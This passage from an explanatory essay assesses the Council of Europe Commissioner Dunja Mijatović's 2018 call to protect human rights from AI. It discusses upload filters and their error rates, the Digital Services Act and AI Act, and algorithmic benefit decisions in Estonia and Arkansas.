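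The committee also worried that governments could get rid of speech they could not lawfully ban by pressing companies to remove it "voluntarily". In its first year, a unit at Europol, the EU police agency, assessed 11,000 messages on 31 platforms, and the platforms reportedly removed 91.4% of the material. Some of what Europol processed was legal and only broke a platform's terms of service. The aim was legitimate, but the legal basis was weak, and a user who lost a lawful post this way had no obvious state decision to appeal against.

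The case for filters is that people upload far more than moderators can watch, and violent videos spread quickly. The committee accepted the need to act against incitement, but objected that algorithms could not detect irony or critical analysis. That objection is weaker now because software is much better at detecting both than it was in 2018. But a filter can still block a great deal of lawful speech when unlawful uploads are rare, which was a large part of the problem with upload filters.

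When Mijatović wrote, the European Parliament was considering a draft Copyright Directive whose Article 13 would have made platforms liable for works that users uploaded without permission. Record companies and other rights holders said that platforms made money from their works and paid too little for them. Critics replied that platforms facing this liability would scan everything and block whatever looked doubtful. Mijatović shared their concern about free expression. Two days after her comment, Parliament voted to reopen the text, and in 2019 it approved a final version in which Article 13 had become Article 17.

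Suppose users upload a million items, 1% of them infringe copyright, and a filter classifies 99% of each kind correctly. It blocks 9,900 of the 10,000 infringing items. It also blocks 9,900 of the 990,000 lawful ones, so half of what it blocks is lawful. If 10% of uploads infringed copyright, the same filter would block 99,000 infringing items and 9,000 lawful ones, so one blocked item in twelve would be lawful. To reduce the lawful share of blocked items to 1% at the original rate of infringement, the filter would have to classify about 99.99% of lawful uploads correctly.

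Being able to complain about a wrongly blocked upload is much less useful when timing matters, as with a parody of a politician that comes back online only after the election. It may be good enough for a wedding video with a pop song in it, and a defender of the filter can point out that it leaves 99% of lawful uploads alone.

In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected Poland's request to annul Article 17. The court agreed that the article in practice requires platforms to check uploads in advance, often with automatic filters, and that this limits free expression, but upheld it because of its safeguards. Rights holders must first supply information about their works, users may upload parody, and platforms must have procedures for correcting mistakes. Platforms also don't have to block material if they would need to independently assess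 whether it was unlawful.

The judges added that a filter that "might not distinguish adequately" between lawful and unlawful content would violate freedom of expression. They did not say what error rate is adequate, but a filter that blocks as many lawful items as unlawful ones would probably fail. A platform could comply by blocking only near-exact copies and letting doubtful items through, though this would allow more piracy. The critics therefore lost the case, but the judges accepted much of their argument. The digital rights group EFF still complained that the ruling "falls short of banning upload filters altogether".

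The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to most online platforms since February 2024, deals more directly with Mijatović's complaint about secrecy. A platform that removes a post must give the user its reasons and disclose whether it used software to decide. The user can complain, and the platform cannot use software alone to decide the complaint. Platforms must also publish indicators of their filters' accuracy and possible rate of error, though small firms are exempt. The choice of indicator matters, because the filter in the example is 99% accurate but wrong about half of what it blocks. The Act does not require platforms to publish the filters themselves, and it does not apply in Council of Europe states outside the EU, such as the United Kingdom and Turkey.

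### Bots, adverts and ranking

Mijatović gave only one sentence to bots, troll armies, targeted adverts and the algorithms that decide what people see. These can limit expression without removing any posts. A troll army can frighten a journalist into silence, and a post that a platform ranks very low will reach hardly anyone. Article 10 also protects the right to receive information, so ranking affects readers as well as authors.

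Mijatović's later warning in Warsaw about echo chambers was less well supported. The Council of Europe committee had called the evidence for them in Europe "mixed", because people usually get their information from several sources.

Under the Digital Services Act, platforms must explain the main criteria they use to rank content, and the largest must offer a ranking that doesn't rely on profiling. The Act also bans platforms from targeting adverts using profiles based on sensitive data, such as health or political opinions. This ban could protect the woman with the fitness app, because the EU's highest court ruled in August 2022 that data can count as sensitive even if they reveal such facts only indirectly. The case was about declarations of interests that Lithuania published online, in which a partner's name could reveal a person's sexual orientation.

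## What she asked of states, and what has been done since

In 2018, Mijatović wrote that people need to understand the reasoning behind algorithmic decisions, hold someone accountable for them and "challenge these decisions in effective ways". The Digital Services Act has since given similar protection to people whose posts a platform removes.

A person can have transparency, accountability or remedy without the other two. Transparency means people can see how an authority or company reached a decision. Accountability means somebody must answer for the decision, and remedy means a person harmed by it can get it corrected.

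The Council of Europe's *Human rights by design* (2023), in which Mijatović reviewed states' progress on AI, reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined the country's tax administration €2.75 million in 2021 for using a discriminatory algorithm in the childcare benefits scandal. The fine held the tax administration to account, but the parents received none of the money. In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled that a food-delivery company's system for allocating work indirectly discriminated against riders. The riders' side won even though the company had not disclosed how the system calculated their scores.

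### The requests and the law behind them

Mijatović also asked states to apply existing human rights standards and make companies respect them. She asked them to teach the public "AI literacy", equip national human rights structures (ombudsmen, equality bodies and human rights institutions) to deal with AI, and adopt "strict regulations".

Her request about companies relies on states' positive obligations, and *K.U. v. Finland* (2008) shows how these work online. Someone had posted a sexual advert on a dating site in the name of a 12-year-old boy. The internet provider refused to identify the person to the police, and Finnish courts had no power to compel it. No official had harmed the boy, but the European Court of Human Rights found that Finland had violated his right to private life because its law put the culprit's anonymity ahead of the boy's protection. A state could similarly violate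 the Convention by leaving people unprotected against a company's software. It has considerable freedom in how it protects them, though, and the Court does not expect it to prevent every harm.

States must also provide an effective remedy, which means a real chance to challenge a decision before a body that can put it right. This body need not be a court.

One of the existing standards Mijatović cited was the Council of Europe's modernised data protection treaty, Convention 108+. Under it, nobody should be subject to a significant decision made by a machine alone unless their views are considered. People can ask for the reasoning behind data processing when the results are applied to them, and organisations must examine the likely effect on people's rights before they start processing data. These rules suit her purpose well, but the treaty did not open for signature until October 2018, so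 it bound nobody when she recommended it as a starting point in July. The 1981 treaty it updates was binding but had no rule on automated decisions.

She also cited the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under them, companies should look for the harm they may do to people's rights, act on what they find, check whether this worked and report on it. The principles do not bind companies, but states have a duty to protect people from abuses by business, and those harmed should have access to a remedy.

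Mijatović writes that the private sector "bears the responsibility" for designing and using AI, yet she addresses most of her requests to governments. Mijatović (2019), in *Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights calls for human rights*, explained that because states must protect everyone's rights, they have to ensure that companies' AI does not violate them. Both can therefore be responsible for the same harmful system, the company for the system itself and the state for having no law against it.

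### Disability benefits in Estonia

Mijatović applied these ideas to Estonia's government in her *Report of the Commissioner for Human Rights of the Council of Europe* (2018).

At the start of 2016, 97,459 people in Estonia received incapacity pensions, which the country was replacing with a system meant to help more of them work. From July 2016, the Estonian Unemployment Insurance Fund assessed what each person could still do. NGOs told Mijatović during her June 2018 visit that "machines and algorithms" had automatically re-evaluated people's incapacity. They said some disabled people had lost benefits because the national e-health platform held incomplete data and too few people had been interviewed in person.

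Mijatović qualified this with "reportedly" and did not name the NGOs or say how many people were affected. But she worded her recommendation as if algorithms were already known to have caused the errors. She urged the authorities to investigate "errors related to the use of algorithms in decisions about social benefits" and to make sure that they did not happen again.

Good evidence supports the complaint about data. The National Audit Office of Estonia's *State's activity upon preparing for the work ability reform* (2017) reported that some of the health data needed for assessments were missing and the rest were of poor quality. The Fund had to ask doctors and hospitals for more information in almost half of all cases. This also counts slightly against the NGOs' account, since it shows the Fund often noticed the gaps and tried to fill them. The auditors did not say anyone had wrongly lost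 a benefit.

The evidence for automation is much weaker. According to the Estonian Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications' official account, *Work ability support system*, an expert doctor assesses each application and sees the applicant if the data conflict. The Fund did have special software for the job, TETRIS, which its maker, Nortal, describes in *Helping people with reduced work ability return to the labor market*. But according to *Automated Decision-Making in The EU Member State's Public Administration* (Zolkin, Chochia and Hoffmann, 2023), the Fund gained an explicit legal power to decide cases without human involvement only on 15 March 2019. The automated decisions the paper describes concern unemployment insurance, not disability.

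Most likely, software helped prepare assessments and doctors then decided on them, often without meeting the person. People could still have lost benefits this way, particularly if the doctors trusted an incomplete file. Some may also have lost income because of delays. ERR News's *Work ability reform* reported on 113 applicants who had waited more than 45 working days, which a benefits official attributed partly to requests for more information.

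The Government of Estonia (2018) did not clear this up in its published reply, dated 25 September. It corrected Mijatović's figures on poverty among older people, disputed her description of care homes and said it planned to "adapt, not create per se" 900 places for people with dementia. It did not mention algorithms, benefit decisions or robots. Officials who checked the report that closely probably noticed the recommendation, but their silence does not show that the NGOs were right. The NGOs may not all have thought it a priority. In *Commissioner's recommendations deserve consideration*, the Estonian Human Rights Centre welcomed her point about AI in elderly care but did not mention benefit decisions.

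Estonia does not seem to have published the investigation she asked for. The think tank Praxis evaluated the reform, but its *Mid-term evaluation of the measure creation and implementation of the work ability support system* aimed more broadly to find out how the new policy was working and whether it would meet its goals.

A judgment a year later did more for claimants. An earlier assessment had found a claimant's work ability reduced, but the Fund's assessment found no reduction. When the claimant objected, the same doctor looked at the file again and reached the same conclusion. In *Töövõime hindamise ja puude raskusastme tuvastamise otsused peavad olema arusaadavalt põhjendatud* (2019), Estonia's Supreme Court (Riigikohus) ruled that the Fund had to explain in plain language how it had reached its decisions, and could not simply copy regulations into them. If a claimant objected, the Fund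 had to investigate further and consider asking a second expert.

The court's notice mentions neither automation nor Mijatović, so she can't take credit for the ruling. But a claimant has much the same need for reasons she can understand and a review by someone else, whether the error in reading her file came from a tired doctor or a bad program.

*Töövõime hindamine* (2026), a letter from Estonia's Chancellor of Justice, its ombudsman, to a dissatisfied claimant, describes how this works now. The Chancellor accepts that health records can still be incomplete. If they conflict with what an applicant says, the Fund must ask the applicant's doctors for details. The applicant has 30 days to challenge the decision at the Fund or in an administrative court. The court can waive its fee, and the applicant does not need a lawyer because the court must gather evidence itself if necessary.

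This is formally close to an effective remedy, but the Estonian Human Rights Centre says people still turn to the Estonian Chamber of Disabled People because they are unhappy with the decisions or do not understand them.

### Care robots and underfunded watchdogs

Mijatović also asked Estonia to consider guidelines on robots and AI in long-term care. Tallinn was already testing alarm buttons, remote health checks and video consultations, which can help people stay in their own homes. She worried about who would see the data, and whether machines that keep people with dementia safe might also restrict their freedom to move. Some older people in a study she cited said they most missed an informal chat with the nurse. Mijatović concluded that states should judge such technology by its benefits to older people, and not only by the money it saves.

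Mijatović's visit to Estonia also showed that equipping national human rights structures to deal with AI would take money and specialist skills. Estonia's equality commissioner received 440 complaints in 2017, up from 90 in 2011, but had lost about 60% of her resources when a temporary grant ended. She told Mijatović that AI could create new kinds of discrimination and that equality bodies would need special skills to deal with it. Her office could not afford to help people take discrimination cases to court, so it was unlikely to be able to hire a data scientist.

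Estonia's Chancellor of Justice (Õiguskantsler) had more staff, and by 2025 she was doing the kind of work Mijatović had in mind. The Estonian Unemployment Insurance Fund (Eesti Töötukassa) had used a machine-learning model in counselling since 2020. In *Prognoosimudeli OTT kasutamine Eesti Töötukassa töös* (2025), the Chancellor told the Fund that her office was examining the legal and practical problems of AI in public services.

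### The other benefits case

In the 2018 comment, Mijatović mentions software that "wrongfully excluded" people from healthcare and disability benefits, but she does not say where. The most likely place is Arkansas. In 2016, the state began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Nurses had previously used their own judgement. After the change, many people lost hours of help with eating, washing and getting out of bed, and some of them sued. The lawsuits revealed that the software did not properly account for cerebral palsy. In May 2018, a judge ordered the state to stop using it because officials had not given the public proper notice of the change.

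Arkansas is an imperfect match because it mostly reduced people's care rather than excluding them. But it is a much stronger example than Estonia because lawyers were able to examine the algorithm and found a specific mistake. The algorithm also followed fixed rules, so the case supports treating simple software and AI as the same problem, as Mijatović does.

### What was missing from the comment

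Mijatović weakened her case in Estonia by leaving out the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which had applied for just over two weeks when she arrived. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions include decisions that a national law authorises with suitable safeguards. She could have asked the government whether a person was taking these decisions and, if not, which law allowed it. Those questions would have been harder to ignore than a general call for an investigation.

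Under Article 22, a government can still argue that a decision is not fully automated because an official approved it, even if the official approves whatever the software suggests. The EU's highest court made this argument harder in December 2023, when it ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

Another weakness is that the phrase "strict regulations" is vague. Mijatović did not propose a particular rule, say who should enforce it or suggest a penalty, so a government could have published ethical guidelines and claimed to have done what she asked.

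The best defence of Mijatović's comment is that two pages can only set an agenda, and that she filled in much of the detail within a year. Her recommendation of 14 May 2019, which the Council of Europe's *Unboxing artificial intelligence* (2019) announced, covered ten areas and came with a checklist. In it she made requests that a campaigner can check. She wanted public bodies to assess an AI system's effect on human rights before buying, developing or using it, and to publish the results. They should also consult the public, at least when buying and assessing a system, and independent bodies should supervise its use.

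By 2023, she was also more specific about enforcement. She wanted courts and regulators to be able to make companies disclose information, stop using a harmful system, delete its data or even destroy the system.

### Her verdict in 2023

Mijatović consulted 30 heads and senior representatives of national human rights structures for her follow-up, and concluded that states had followed some of her advice, but inconsistently. Twenty-one of the 46 member states (Russia had left by then) had plans on business and human rights, but few of the plans dealt with AI. No state seemed to have consulted the public about a particular AI system. The Netherlands and Ireland had courses in AI literacy, but these taught general ethics more than human rights law.

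She thought governments relied too heavily on data protection law. A data protection authority can fine a company for misusing personal information, but it may lack the powers or expertise to deal with discrimination. Some systems also affect people's rights without using any personal data.

She credited the Netherlands, her most encouraging example, with being the first member state to require human rights assessments before public bodies use algorithms to evaluate people. This was too generous, because one of the documents she linked to is a parliamentary motion, which can press the Dutch government to act but is not a law.

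She was also imprecise about a case from The Hague. In 2020, a court there struck down a law that let the government use a risk model to look for welfare fraud. Mijatović wrote that the model had led to mistaken repayment demands that ruined families, but those demands came from the separate childcare benefits scandal. The judgment is still a good example of a remedy, because it ended the model's use for everyone, not just the people who sued.

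Other remedies were slow. The privacy group noyb had waited more than three years for final decisions on some of its complaints against large platforms. One participant in Mijatović's consultation suggested that in discrimination cases, whoever uses an algorithm should have to prove it is fair. This would help claimants who cannot see how the algorithm works, like the Bologna riders.

### The treaty and the AI Act

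Mijatović's term ended on 31 March 2024. On 17 May, the Council of Europe adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty that states outside Europe can also join. It requires governments to assess the risks of AI to human rights, give affected people enough information to challenge decisions, and provide effective remedies. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, to enter into force.

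The treaty is weakest on private companies. Governments must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each government can either apply the treaty's rules or take "other appropriate measures" against the risks. This falls short of what Mijatović wanted in 2018, although a government that chooses very light measures is still bound by its positive obligations under the 1950 Convention.

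The EU's AI Act, also adopted in 2024, comes closer to "strict regulations". It sets specific duties, requires each country to appoint regulators, and allows fines for the most serious violations of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. However, each country can decide whether to fine its own public authorities, so a benefits office that breaks the rules may not face a fine.

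In her 2023 follow-up, Mijatović discussed drafts of both texts but claimed no credit for either. She reported that European networks of equality bodies and human rights institutions were attending the treaty negotiations as observers. She had wanted them to have this sort of role, but their attendance does not show that her 2018 comment influenced the result.

The AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if authorities use it to decide who gets essential public benefits. The makers of such systems must check the quality of their data and design the systems so that people can oversee them, and public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using them. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital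 Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). A disabled person who loses a benefit because of such a system will have to rely on older law until at least December 2027.

The EU's AI Act will not cover every benefits program, because it excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Estonia's automated unemployment decisions are probably excluded for this reason. The Estonian Unemployment Insurance Fund has granted unemployment insurance benefit automatically since October 2019 and refused it automatically since February 2023. Its software checks official registers to see whether applicants are unemployed, have paid contributions for at least 12 of the last 36 months, and lost their last job involuntarily.

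Zolkin and colleagues, whose lead author works at the Fund, argue that this is lawful because the rules leave no room for judgement and an applicant's opinion cannot change what is in the registers. But the employer enters the reason a job ended, and if it records a dismissal as a resignation, the software will apply the rule correctly and still refuse the benefit to someone who is entitled to it. That person's protection is Article 22 and the instructions in the Fund's decision for challenging it.
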